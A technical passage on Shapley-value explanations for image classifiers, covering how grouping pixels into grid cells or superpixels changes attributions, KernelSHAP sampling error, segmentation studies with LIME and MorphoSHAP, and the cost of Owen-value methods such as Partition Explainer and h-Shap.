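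To see why, split v into interaction terms. For every set T of pixels, let a(T) be the part of the score that appears only when all of T is visible, beyond what the smaller sets within T already account for. The score of a coalition is then

$$v(S) = v(\text{none}) + \sum_{\emptyset \ne T \subseteq S} a(T).$$

The values a(T) are calculated from v, starting with single pixels. A single pixel's term is its score on its own minus v(none). A pair's term is the pair's score minus v(none) and the two single-pixel terms, and so on for larger sets. Any value function has exactly one such set of terms.

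Each term pays out a(T) when all the members of T are visible. The members are interchangeable, so they share it equally, as in PolySHAP. A pixel's Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

With groups as players, the same term pays out when every group that contains a pixel of T is visible. Let g(T) be the number of these groups. They are now the interchangeable players, so each gets a(T)/g(T), however many pixels of T it contains. The value of a group G and the sum of its pixels' values are

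$$\Phi_G = \sum_{T \cap G \ne \emptyset} \frac{a(T)}{g(T)}, \qquad \sum_{i \in G}\phi_i = \sum_{T \cap G \ne \emptyset} a(T)\,\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose the classifier's score is 1 if pixels 1, 2 and 3 are all visible and 0 otherwise. The score has one term, which the three pixels share equally, so each gets 1/3. Now group the pixels as {1, 2} and {3}. The score is 1 only if both groups are visible, so each group gets 1/2. Adding up the original pixel values instead gives 2/3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second.

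Pixel 3's value changes because grouping the other two pixels changes the orders in which the pixels can appear. If pixels appear one at a time, pixel 3 is last in a third of all orders and earns the full point in those, so its value is 1/3. If the first two always appear together, pixel 3 is last in half the orders, so its value is 1/2. Both values are correct, but for different ways of revealing the image.

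Redundant evidence gives the same numbers. If any one of the three pixels is enough for a score of 1, each pixel again gets 1/3, while the two groups get 1/2 each. The group containing two of these pixels gets no more credit than the group containing one.

The difference can be much greater with larger groups. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid has 1,024 pixels. If an interaction requires all the pixels of one cell and a single pixel of its neighbour, summing the pixel values gives the first cell 99.9% of the interaction, while calculating values for whole cells gives each cell half.

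### When grouping and adding agree

A term contributes equally to both calculations if it contains the same number of pixels from every group it touches. This is true of every term within a single group and every interaction between two pixels, since the two pixels are either in the same group or in two groups with one pixel each. Therefore, if v has no interactions among three or more pixels, a group's value equals the sum of its pixels' values for any grouping. The two can also be equal when v has higher-order interactions, if the differences from those terms happen to cancel.

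For example, suppose we merge the head and body in the dog photograph into one region, "dog". This region scores 0.6 on its own and the grass scores 0, so the dog's value is ½(0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7. The separate values of head and body added up to 0.717. The difference of 0.017 comes entirely from the small interaction of 0.1 among head, body and grass, because the dog receives half of this term as one player but two thirds as two.

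Merging two regions can also change the value of a third. If body and grass are merged instead, the head's value rises from 0.433 to 0.45, although the head and the classifier's scores are unchanged. With superpixels, moving a border in one corner of an image may therefore change the attribution of a region in another corner, but only if the two areas are involved in the same higher-order interactions.

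The value of 0.45 equals the estimate from the first pair of coalitions in the section on sampling error. A coalition and its complement divide the image into two groups, and their combined equation gives each group's exact Shapley value in a game with those two groups as the players. Paired KernelSHAP treats this value as a measurement of the sum of the members' separate Shapley values, so the equation's error is the difference between the group's value and that sum.

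Tabular models often represent a categorical variable, such as marital status, by several columns of zeros and ones. Seldon's software lets users treat these columns as one player, or estimate a value for each column and add the values up, which takes longer. Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP* demonstrates both methods on a logistic regression. That model is additive on the log-odds scale with a single reference input, so grouping and adding must give the same exact values. For an image network, the exact values generally differ between the two methods.

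This makes it hard to check a coarse heatmap against a fine one. With the earlier assumptions (σ = 0.1 and the default budget), the typical error is 0.014 for the sum of four cells on the 14 by 14 grid and 0.006 for the matching cell on the 7 by 7 grid. The two could differ by 0.03 through sampling alone, which is almost twice the mean attribution of a coarse cell. A larger difference may come from interactions, in which case drawing more samples would not remove it. Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players in groups, avoid the mismatch because the values within each group add up to the group's value.

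### Interactions that disappear into a group

Grouping can also simplify the game. An interaction among pixels in the same cell becomes part of that cell's individual effect, which an additive fit can reproduce exactly. If pixels 1, 2 and 3 form one cell, that cell has a value of 1 and the fit leaves no residual.

DebugML's *sum of parts* makes this argument for group attributions in general. Insertion error is the mismatch between the attributions and the model's output as features are added. When features interact, this error can grow exponentially if each feature gets one score. In DebugML's example, a fixed number of group scores reduces the error to zero. But the groups have to match the interactions, and DebugML builds models that work with suitable groups from the start. A square grid divides every image at the same places regardless of its content, so the grid's cells may not match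 the interactions.

In the dog photograph, the linear residual σ depends on which regions are merged. It is 0.19 with three separate regions. Merging head and body, which interact strongly, reduces it to 0.10. Merging body and grass raises it to 0.25, because the interaction between head and body remains and now lies between two larger players. The earlier calculations kept σ at 0.1 for every grid, so they may understate or overstate the gain from coarser cells.

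### From one number per region to a heatmap

A group's Shapley value is a single number that doesn't show where in the group the effect comes from. Heatmaps still show a colour for each pixel. Captum and DIANNA both copy a region's value to all of its pixels, so a cell worth 0.02 on the 7 by 7 grid appears as 1,024 pixels worth 0.02 each. The pixel values in such a map no longer add up to the difference between the scores of the intact and masked images. If that difference is 0.8, they add up to about 819.

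Dividing each region's value by its number of pixels restores the total. For a square grid, this changes only the scale of the map, but for irregular superpixels it can change which region looks most important. Suppose one superpixel has 2,000 pixels and a value of 0.10, and another has 500 pixels and a value of 0.05. Copying the values to every pixel makes the larger region twice as bright as the smaller one, while dividing them makes the smaller region twice as bright. Captum can also return one number per region, which avoids having to choose between copying and dividing.

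Copying values also requires matching each one to the right segment. DIANNA's code hides segment j when player j is absent, but takes the colour of segment j from position j − 1 in the list of values, so each value appears to end up on the segment after its own.

Even with correct numbering, spreading a cell's value evenly assumes that its pixels contribute equally. The minimum-norm rule implies the same assumption when the data don't determine a split. If the pixel regression used only coalitions made up of whole cells, the data would determine each cell's total but not how to distribute it among the pixels. The minimum-norm solution would then divide each total equally among the cell's pixels.

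The assumption is wrong at the edge of an object. If the dog fills half of a cell and the rest is lawn with no effect on the score, an even spread assigns half of the cell's attribution to the lawn. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection for image captions in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*. They accept that square superpixels make the computation more feasible, but object that the squares reduce detail and need not correspond to meaningful parts of the image. The result also depends on the chosen regions when superpixels are irregular. Xplique's *Kernel Shap*, another implementation, lets users supply their own grouping, according to its documentation.

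### Opposite effects in one region

The most misleading case is a region that contains evidence both for and against the class. Suppose a cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers the dog's ear and a cat's paw. The 14 by 14 grid splits this cell into four. In the table below, the effects of these four cells on the score for "dog" add up, with no interactions between them. A second coarse cell covers part of the lawn.

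| Coarse cell | Values of its four smaller cells | Value of the coarse cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ear and paw | 0.06, −0.05, 0.01, 0 | 0.02 |
| Lawn | 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.02 |

Both coarse cells have the same value, slightly above the average of 0.016, and the heatmap gives them the same colour. If the paw's effect had been −0.07, the first cell would have had a value of zero. A value of zero doesn't prove that a player never changes the score. Hiding only the ear or only the paw would have changed the score considerably.

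A finer grid would reveal the problem, but more samples would not, because 0.02 is the correct Shapley value of the coarse cell. At the default budget, the finer grid's typical error of 0.007 is small compared with the effects of the ear and the paw, so KernelSHAP would find both. But it could not reliably detect the lawn's four values of 0.005, whereas the coarse grid, with a typical error of 0.006, would probably show that the lawn has some effect. Even in this one image, the better grid depends on which part the user wants to understand.

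## Image experiments that vary the number and shape of regions

Experiments on image networks that divide each image into 50 or more regions can't compare the estimates with exact Shapley values. Instead, they usually measure how the classifier's output changes as regions appear or disappear, or check whether repeated runs agree and whether the highlighted area matches an object a person has marked.

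### What the scores measure

The insertion score starts from the masked image and reveals the regions one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. The deletion score starts from the intact image and hides them in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output against the fraction of regions revealed or hidden. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. In the three-region example, the exact values rank the head first, then the body, then the grass. Revealing the regions in this order gives outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, for an insertion score of 0.40. Hiding them gives 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.17.

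Both scores depend only on the order of the values, so an estimate of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.01 would score the same as the exact values of 0.433, 0.283 and 0.083.

An incorrect order can score better than the correct one. Suppose that revealing one or both of a dog's ears raises the output by 0.7 and that revealing the tail always adds 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.35 for each ear and 0.30 for the tail. Revealing both ears before the tail gives an insertion score of 0.63, but revealing one ear, then the tail, then the other ear gives 0.73, because the second ear adds nothing. Deletion, where lower scores are better, favours the correct order, with 0.60 against 0.73.

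Both scores also depend on how the classifier reacts to half-masked images, so Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stop their deletion test after deleting 15% of the pixels. They also confirm an earlier finding that different scores seem to measure different properties of an explanation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested the insertion and deletion scores on networks whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew which pixels mattered. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. They ranked attribution methods by how well each found the relevant pixels, then compared this true ranking with the rankings from insertion and deletion. When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlation with the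 true ranking was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. Insertion therefore ranked the methods poorly in this test, although a hand-built colour counter is very different from a trained classifier.

Run-to-run consistency is usually the Spearman correlation between the rankings from two runs with different random masks, averaged over all pairs of runs. It measures repeatability, so a method that always ranked regions by size would score 1. It also gives the order of unimportant regions as much weight as that of important ones. Suppose 5 of 49 regions matter equally and the other 44 not at all. Even if every run put the same five at the top, the correlation would be only about 0.27, because noise would determine the rest of the ranking.

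The Jaccard coefficient is often used to measure how much an explanation overlaps with annotated objects. It is the area shared by the explanation and the annotation, divided by the total area covered by either. Because it measures agreement with a human annotator, a correct explanation should score badly if the network recognises boats by the water around them.

### How algorithms draw the regions

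A square grid gives exactly as many regions as the user asks for. The other common methods follow colours and edges.

SLIC groups pixels by colour and position. It places k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart, where N is the number of pixels. It then assigns each pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where d_c is the difference in colour and d_s the distance in the image. (Here m sets how compact the regions are and has nothing to do with the budget.) SLIC moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats these steps until the centres settle. With k = 50 on a 224 by 224 image, S is about 32 pixels, the width of a cell in the 7 by 7 grid.

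Quickshift, LIME's default, also treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position. It links every point to a close neighbour in a denser part of this space, then cuts the long links. The groups that remain linked are the regions. Felzenszwalb's method starts with each pixel as its own group and merges neighbouring groups if the contrast between them is small compared with the variation inside them. Its regions differ widely in size. Neither method lets the user set the number of regions directly, as Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*.

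Segment Anything is a neural network trained to outline objects, so it can outline a whole dog even if the head and body have different colours. But its outlines can overlap or leave gaps, so one has to turn them into separate regions before using them as players.

### KernelSHAP on single pixels

In *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) ran KernelSHAP with every pixel as a player on 28 by 28 images from MNIST (the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2) and Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts, trousers and pullovers). For each image, they kept the K pixels with the highest attributions, set the rest to zero and checked whether the classifier still gave the same label. They call the percentage of images whose label did not change "faithfulness".

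| Method | MNIST, K = 200 | K = 300 | K = 400 | Fashion-MNIST, K = 200 | K = 300 | K = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 99.10 | 99.52 | 99.52 | 92.93 | 94.43 | 94.43 |
| AIM | 96.16 | 96.95 | 97.30 | 90.66 | 93.13 | 97.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 67.33 | 67.33 | 67.33 | 52.30 | 59.63 | 62.77 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. It needs access to the network's internals but does not sample coalitions. AIM, Vo and colleagues' method, trains a network to produce explanations. For comparison, a classifier that gave every masked image the same label would pass about a third of the time.

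KernelSHAP's low score is what one would expect from noisy estimates, but the paper doesn't give its budget, fill or solver settings. At Captum's default of 25 model runs, the regression would have at most 23 equations for 783 unknowns. At the SHAP library's default, it would have a unique solution, with a typical error of 0.006 to 0.007 under the earlier assumptions (σ = 0.1 and a total of 0.8). That total would average about 0.005 per pixel over the roughly 150 non-black pixels in a typical MNIST digit, so the error would still be larger than the average attribution.

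The identical scores at all three values of K probably come from the black background. Black has the value zero, so setting a black pixel to zero leaves the image unchanged. If KernelSHAP also filled removed pixels with zero, removing a black pixel had no effect, and the SHAP library gives such pixels an attribution of exactly zero. The ranking would then start with the digit's positive pixels, continue with more than 600 black ones and end with the digit's negative pixels. Fewer than 200 pixels are positive, so going from K = 200 to K = 400 would only add black pixels, and the classifier would receive the same image each time.

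If this is right, 67.33% is how often the classifier recognises a digit from only the parts KernelSHAP rated as positive. Noise would give many useful pixels the wrong sign and leave gaps in the strokes. The other results also fit this explanation. Clothes fill much more of the frame than digits, and KernelSHAP's score on Fashion-MNIST rises with K. Integrated Gradients also gives black pixels a value of zero if its blank image is black, and its scores stop changing at K = 300. However, a coding error could also have produced three identical numbers.

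The experiment shows that a much better ranking of pixels exists. It doesn't show how much of KernelSHAP's shortfall is sampling error, because it includes no exact Shapley values. A comparison with larger regions would have helped. Vo and colleagues did divide the images into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, few enough to try every coalition, but they tested only AIM on them. AIM passed for 92.67% of the MNIST images with five patches visible.

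### More regions and less agreement between LIME runs

Most experiments that vary only the segmentation use LIME. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents. They chose three similar document types (invoices, budgets and forms), blacked out regions, and used 100 to 8,000 masked images per explanation. They tried superpixels, a plain grid, and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, with or without a grid over the rest of the page.

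| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes, 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
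| Text boxes, 20 by 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The last five rows are the most useful because the text boxes stay the same and only how the rest of the page is divided changes. Consistency falls at every step, from 0.875 to 0.615. Telnoff and colleagues also found lower consistency for images with more segments.

Quickshift's 0.432 is harder to interpret because its regions are both numerous and irregular, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The runs may also still have agreed about which regions mattered. Runs that always agreed on the top 17% of regions and ordered the rest at random would produce about the same correlation. Much of a scanned page is blank, so a finer segmentation adds many regions whose order is meaningless.

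The best grid depends on whether the metric is insertion or deletion. Moving from the 4 by 4 grid to the 30 by 10 grid worsens insertion from 0.522 to 0.266 but improves deletion from 0.133 to 0.090.

The two rows with no grid show how much these scores depend on what LIME can hide. Both use the same text boxes, but insertion is 0.764 in one and 0.179 in the other. When the text boxes are the only regions, LIME apparently never hides the rest of the page, so the insertion test starts from a page with its text blacked out. When the rest of the page is also a region, the test starts from a black image. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is better.

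R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model reproduces, so 1 − R² corresponds to the linear residual. As the grid gets finer, R² falls from 0.571 to 0.244, which suggests that interactions account for more of the variation. The later rise to 0.285 may be an artefact, because a regression with d coefficients and N samples reaches an R² of about d/N even on pure noise.

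A second test concerned identification codes printed on the documents. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on this dataset often rely on these codes and that covering the codes lowers accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them. LIME with SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, probably because SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding paper. The comparison favours text boxes because the 15 documents were selected by their text-box results, but the gap is large.

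### Which LIME results apply to KernelSHAP

The fall in consistency should carry over from LIME to KernelSHAP because their error formulas are nearly the same. LIME shows each region with probability 1/2, and in the document study its distance weights vary little between typical samples. By ordinary regression theory, each coefficient then has a typical error of about 2σ/√N when N is well above the number of regions. The typical error for KernelSHAP is σ√(2H/m), where H grows only slowly with the number of players. With either method, dividing the same evidence among more regions shrinks the attributions while the noise stays about the same.

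For KernelSHAP, the expected correlation between the attributions from two independent runs is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma n/m},$$

where γ again compares the linear residual with the differences between attributions. For the invented dog that covers a tenth of the image, 1,024 model runs give a correlation of about 0.97 on a 7 by 7 grid and 0.57 on a 14 by 14 grid. The finer grid would need about 21,600 runs to reach 0.97. (These are correlations of the attributions themselves. The rank correlations would be lower, since most of the image has no effect.)

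The document study's numbers for LIME don't apply directly to KernelSHAP. Pairing samples removes the error that interactions between two regions cause in KernelSHAP, but LIME doesn't pair its samples. KernelSHAP also uses many of its model runs on nearly empty and nearly full images, where the residual may be larger or smaller than in LIME's half-covered images. KernelSHAP with Quickshift regions, which the document study didn't test, could therefore be more consistent than the study's 0.432.

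### Regions that fit the evidence

A region that crosses an object's edge also highlights some background, which limits how precise a heatmap can be, whichever method calculates the attributions.

Zhang and colleagues measured this limit with their colour-counting network. They combined precision (the share of the attribution on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the relevant pixels that it covers) into an F₁ score, where 1 is perfect. LIME scored below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's regions, between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift and above 0.6 with Segment Anything. The images are plain coloured patches in which every pixel matters equally, so they suit an algorithm that outlines whole objects. In a photograph of a dog, a network may use only the eyes, and a region that covers the whole dog would then be too large.

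Schallner and colleagues compared segmentations for LIME on a classifier that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They marked the parasite by hand in 100 images of infected cells, 85 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. For these 85, they compared LIME's top region with the marked area. The mean Jaccard coefficient was 0.52 for LIME's default Quickshift, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed. Compact-Watershed grows regions outward from starting points and favours compact ones.

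But tuning explains most of the gap. Schallner and colleagues adjusted each method to maximise its overlap with the marked areas, which raised Quickshift's score from 0.52 to 0.89. The tuned methods differ much less, and their scores show how well a segmentation can match the marked areas when those areas are known in advance.

The highest values are also surprising, because superpixels rarely match a hand-drawn outline almost perfectly. Compact-Watershed scores 0.98, with a standard deviation of only 0.006 across the images. Such values would be easier to explain if the calculation had also counted matching background pixels, because almost any small region would then score well, and Compact-Watershed produces small regions. The ranking of the methods is therefore weak evidence, even for LIME.

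In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied both the segmentation and the attribution formula in the same experiment. They started from RISE, which averages random masks and gives more weight to those with a high model output. The segmentation had a significant effect on their quality score, but the formula had little. This makes it more plausible that segmentation results for LIME also hold for KernelSHAP. However, an indirect quality score like theirs may stay almost the same even when the attributions move much closer to, or further from, the true Shapley values.

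Cafagna and colleagues use SHAP with meaningful regions to explain image captions. They derive the regions from features that the captioning model's visual network computes, and the user chooses how many to extract. They report that the explanations are more expressive and take less computation than those from traditional methods. However, their method requires access to the model's internals.

### MorphoSHAP: nested shapes as players

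*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) keeps KernelSHAP as the estimator but replaces the superpixels with shapes. The method thresholds the image at different brightness levels, takes the connected bright and dark areas, and fills their holes. Any two resulting shapes are either separate or nested. It also labels each shape by size and geometry, so an explanation can show that a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction.

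A pixel stays visible if at least one shape that contains it is in the coalition, so hiding a small shape changes nothing while a larger one around it is visible. In the dog photograph with the grass hidden, the head alone scores 0.2, and the head and body together score 0.6. With "head" and "body" as players, the Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25. With "head" and "whole dog" as players, the head adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.1 and the dog gets 0.5. The heatmap gives each pixel the sum of the values of all shapes that contain it, which is 0.6 on the head and 0.5 on the body.

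Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the method with KernelSHAP on 50 SLIC regions. They averaged the results over two convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

| Dataset | Insertion, MorphoSHAP | Insertion, SLIC | Deletion, MorphoSHAP | Deletion, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.876 | 0.736 | 0.126 | 0.223 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.364 |
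| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.876 | 0.776 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue) | 0.820 | 0.445 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.257 | 0.337 |

ShapBPT, which splits images hierarchically, came between the two on ImageNet, with 0.792 for insertion and 0.175 for deletion.

MorphoSHAP scores better almost everywhere, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each method adds and removes its own units. A single step can reveal a small superpixel for one method and half the image for the other. In the three-region example, merging head and body so that "dog" and "grass" are the only players raises the insertion score from 0.40 to 0.50, although the classifier hasn't changed and both sets of attributions are exact. MorphoSHAP also leaves anything outside its shapes visible in every coalition, so its empty coalition may still show part of the picture.

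Each KernelSHAP-based method had the same nominal budget of 1,024 coalitions, but the number of players probably differed. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report how many shapes an image has, so this inference rests on their running times. MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per ImageNet image and KernelSHAP with SLIC took 0.82 seconds, which is odd if both ran the same networks on 1,024 masked images. In a separate test with budgets from 32 to 4,096 coalitions, each extra coalition added about 4 milliseconds at the low end and only 0.4 milliseconds at the high end.

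A small number of shapes would explain both results. MorphoSHAP uses the SHAP library, which stops after evaluating every coalition, and ten shapes have only 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. KernelSHAP would return exact Shapley values for such images, but with 50 superpixels it samples a tiny fraction of the coalitions. More efficient batches could also explain some of the difference in time.

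The library's selection of ten players may have widened the gap further. If Prabhakaran and colleagues left this setting at its current default for both methods, at least 40 of the 50 superpixels had an attribution of zero, so their order was arbitrary. Few shapes, if any, would have had an attribution of zero for this reason.

The budget test also shows that insertion and deletion scores depend little on sampling error. Raising the budget from 32 to 4,096 coalitions changed insertion from 0.871 to 0.875 and deletion from 0.264 to 0.244, with almost no change after 128. Sampling error should fall by a factor of about 11 over this range if the budget doesn't exhaust the possible coalitions. The choice of fill mattered far more. Replacing mid-grey with black lowered insertion from 0.875 to 0.786 and raised deletion from 0.244 to 0.337, a shift nearly as large as MorphoSHAP's lead over SLIC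 on deletion in ImageNet.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a user study with 43 participants (42 according to another part of the paper). Participants first saw only the part of an image that a method had marked as most important, then chose the class from four options or answered "Not sure". They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM (a heatmap from the network's internal activations) and 85.6% with ShapBPT. Every method revealed the same amount of the image, which was set by the size of MorphoSHAP's top shape.

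Participants then saw the full image with four heatmaps and picked the one or two they found clearest. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. These figures add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for the fourth method, PartitionSHAP. The study is decent evidence that people like explanations made of whole shapes, but it didn't compare these with explanations from KernelSHAP with superpixels.

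### Choosing the number of regions

Insertion and deletion scores don't reliably show how many regions to use. In the document study, a finer grid made insertion worse and deletion better, but in MorphoSHAP, keeping more overlapping shapes improved both. Relaxing the overlap limit from 10% to 90% raised insertion from 0.854 to 0.902 and lowered deletion from 0.249 to 0.213, even though the budget stayed at 1,024. The test took more than four times as long with the looser limit.

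A better starting point for choosing regions is the smallest detail the user needs to see. An identification code needs its own region, but making every region on the page that small would waste model runs on blank paper. The text boxes avoided this by being small only where there was text. If the user doesn't know where the small details are, a finer grid is the simplest way to separate them, but the number of model runs available limits how fine it can be. In the invented dog example, 1,024 model runs are enough for about 50 regions but not for 196.

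On a real image, one can run KernelSHAP several times with different random coalitions and check whether the same regions rank highest each time. Comparing the top regions is more informative than correlating the full rankings, because unimportant regions dominate the correlation. If the top regions change between runs, the explanation needs more model evaluations or fewer regions.

It also helps to repeat the explanation with the grid shifted by half a cell. If each grid gives stable results but the two heatmaps highlight different parts of the image, more sampling won't remove the difference, because each grid defines a different cooperative game. A comparison of their insertion scores should use the same fill and reveal the same number of pixels at each step.

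## Hierarchical partitions: cost theorems and image tests

A grid fine enough to separate a dog's eyes from its ears also cuts an empty sky into dozens of cells. Hierarchical methods avoid this by starting with a few large regions and splitting only those that affect the score. Most of them replace the Shapley value with the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players belong to predefined groups.

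### The Owen value

The Shapley value averages over all orders in which the players can appear, while the Owen value averages only over those in which the members of each group appear consecutively. The groups appear in random order, as do the members within each group. If groups contain smaller groups, the same rule applies at every level. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the resulting values recursive Owen values, or Winter values.

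For images, the groups usually form a binary tree. The whole image is at the top, and each region T either splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂, or stays whole. Let Q be the context, meaning everything already visible when T's turn comes. For a pixel i in T₁, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give the formula

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2 \\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole} \end{cases}$$

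The calculation starts with Q empty and T equal to the whole image. The first line averages over the two possible orders of T₁ and T₂, which are equally likely. The second line divides an unsplit region's marginal contribution equally among its |T| pixels.

In the dog photograph, suppose the first split separates the dog from the grass and the second separates the head from the body. The head adds 0.2 to an empty picture, 0.5 to the body, 0.3 to the grass and 0.7 to both. Each of these four contexts has a weight of one quarter, so the head's Owen value is 0.425. The Shapley value gives the same four contributions weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which is why it comes to 0.433. Other trees give other results:

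| Tree | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with body, then grass | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Body with grass, then head | 0.450 | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| Head with grass, then body | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| Shapley values | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0.083 |

Every row adds up to 0.8. In the first row, the head and body together get 0.7, the dog's value in the grouped game where dog and grass are the only players.

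The Owen value is therefore a different quantity from the Shapley value of the same pixels, and running the model more times does not remove the difference. Rashid and colleagues call both "Shapley values", which can hide the distinction. The two values differ only because of interactions among three or more players. In an interaction between two players, each is equally likely to come last, so each gets half under any tree. In the photograph, head, body and grass share an interaction of 0.1. The Shapley value splits it into thirds, while the Owen value under the first tree gives half to the grass and a quarter each to the head and body. According to SHAP's documentation, the two values agree for linear models. They also agree for any model whose interactions are at most pairwise.

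### The cost of a complete tree

Splitting a region in one context takes two model runs, one with Q and T₁ visible and one with Q and T₂ visible. Each part then has two contexts of its own, so one task becomes four. If a(d) is the number of runs needed to complete a balanced tree of depth d, then

$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a(d) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^{d} - 1).$$

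Rashid and colleagues prove that the number of model evaluations grows as 4^d. (Their printed solution has d − 1 in the exponent, which would mean the first split needs no evaluations.) A balanced tree of depth d has n = 2^d regions at the bottom, so it needs about two thirds of n² evaluations.

The next table uses the same counting method for square grids, with each rectangle cut as close as possible to the middle of its longer side. The counts exclude the two runs for the intact and fully masked images.

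| Players | n | Runs for exact Owen values |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, 4 by 4 | 16 | 170 |
| Cells, 7 by 7 | 49 | 1,802 |
| Cells, 14 by 14 | 196 | 28,842 |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | 1.9 billion |

Exact Owen values for 49 cells take fewer model runs than the 2,146 that KernelSHAP uses by default, and they have no sampling error. At 1,000 masked images a second, computing them takes half a minute for 196 cells but would take three weeks for single pixels, so a method that gives fine detail has to leave most of the tree unexplored.

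### Partition Explainer

The SHAP library includes such a method, called Partition Explainer. According to SHAP's documentation, its tool for masking images builds the tree from axis-aligned splits, which cut rectangles into smaller rectangles regardless of what the image shows. SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source code of an older version, shows how the method spends a limited budget:

1. Run the model on the fully masked and the intact image, and put the whole image in a queue.
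2. Take the entry with the highest priority from the queue. An entry is a region in one particular context, and its priority is the size of the change in score when the region appears, multiplied by the context's weight.
3. Split the region into two halves and run the model twice, adding each half to the context separately.
4. Return each half to the queue in its two new contexts, with half the previous weight.
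5. When the budget runs out, spread the contribution of every unsplit region over its pixels.

The attributions add up to the correct total whenever the search stops, because each split only divides a region's contribution between its two halves. The default budget in this version is 500 model runs. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, credit left on larger regions suits text and images, where crediting a connected piece of the input makes sense, but may be undesirable for tables.

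Even a single small object can use up this budget. Reaching one region at depth d takes one split per level, but the number of contexts doubles each time, so covering all of them takes 2(2^d − 1) runs. On a 224 by 224 image, this is 126 runs for a square 28 pixels wide and 510 for one 14 pixels wide. The search can go deeper by skipping contexts in which the region changes the score very little, but the result then only approximates the Owen value.

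The priority rule can also miss evidence that cancels out, such as the dog's ear and the cat's paw in one coarse cell. A region whose total effect is close to zero stays near the end of the queue, and the heatmap may show nothing there.

### h-Shap: quadrants without contexts

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, reduce the computation much further by keeping only one context, in which everything outside the region being examined is masked. Their method, h-Shap, divides the image into four quadrants and computes the quadrants' exact Shapley values from the 16 possible coalitions. It discards every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold τ and divides the others again. The search stops at a minimum region size of s pixels. All pixels in the surviving regions get the same attribution, and these attributions sum to 1.

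If k of the smallest regions are relevant, h-Shap needs at most 16k log₄(n) model runs. For one relevant pixel in a 256 by 256 image, that is 128 runs, whereas following the same path through a binary tree with all contexts would take 131,070. The saving depends on the relevant area being small. Exploring every pixel of this image takes at most 349,520 runs, which the 16k log₄(n) bound exceeds once about 4% of the pixels are relevant.

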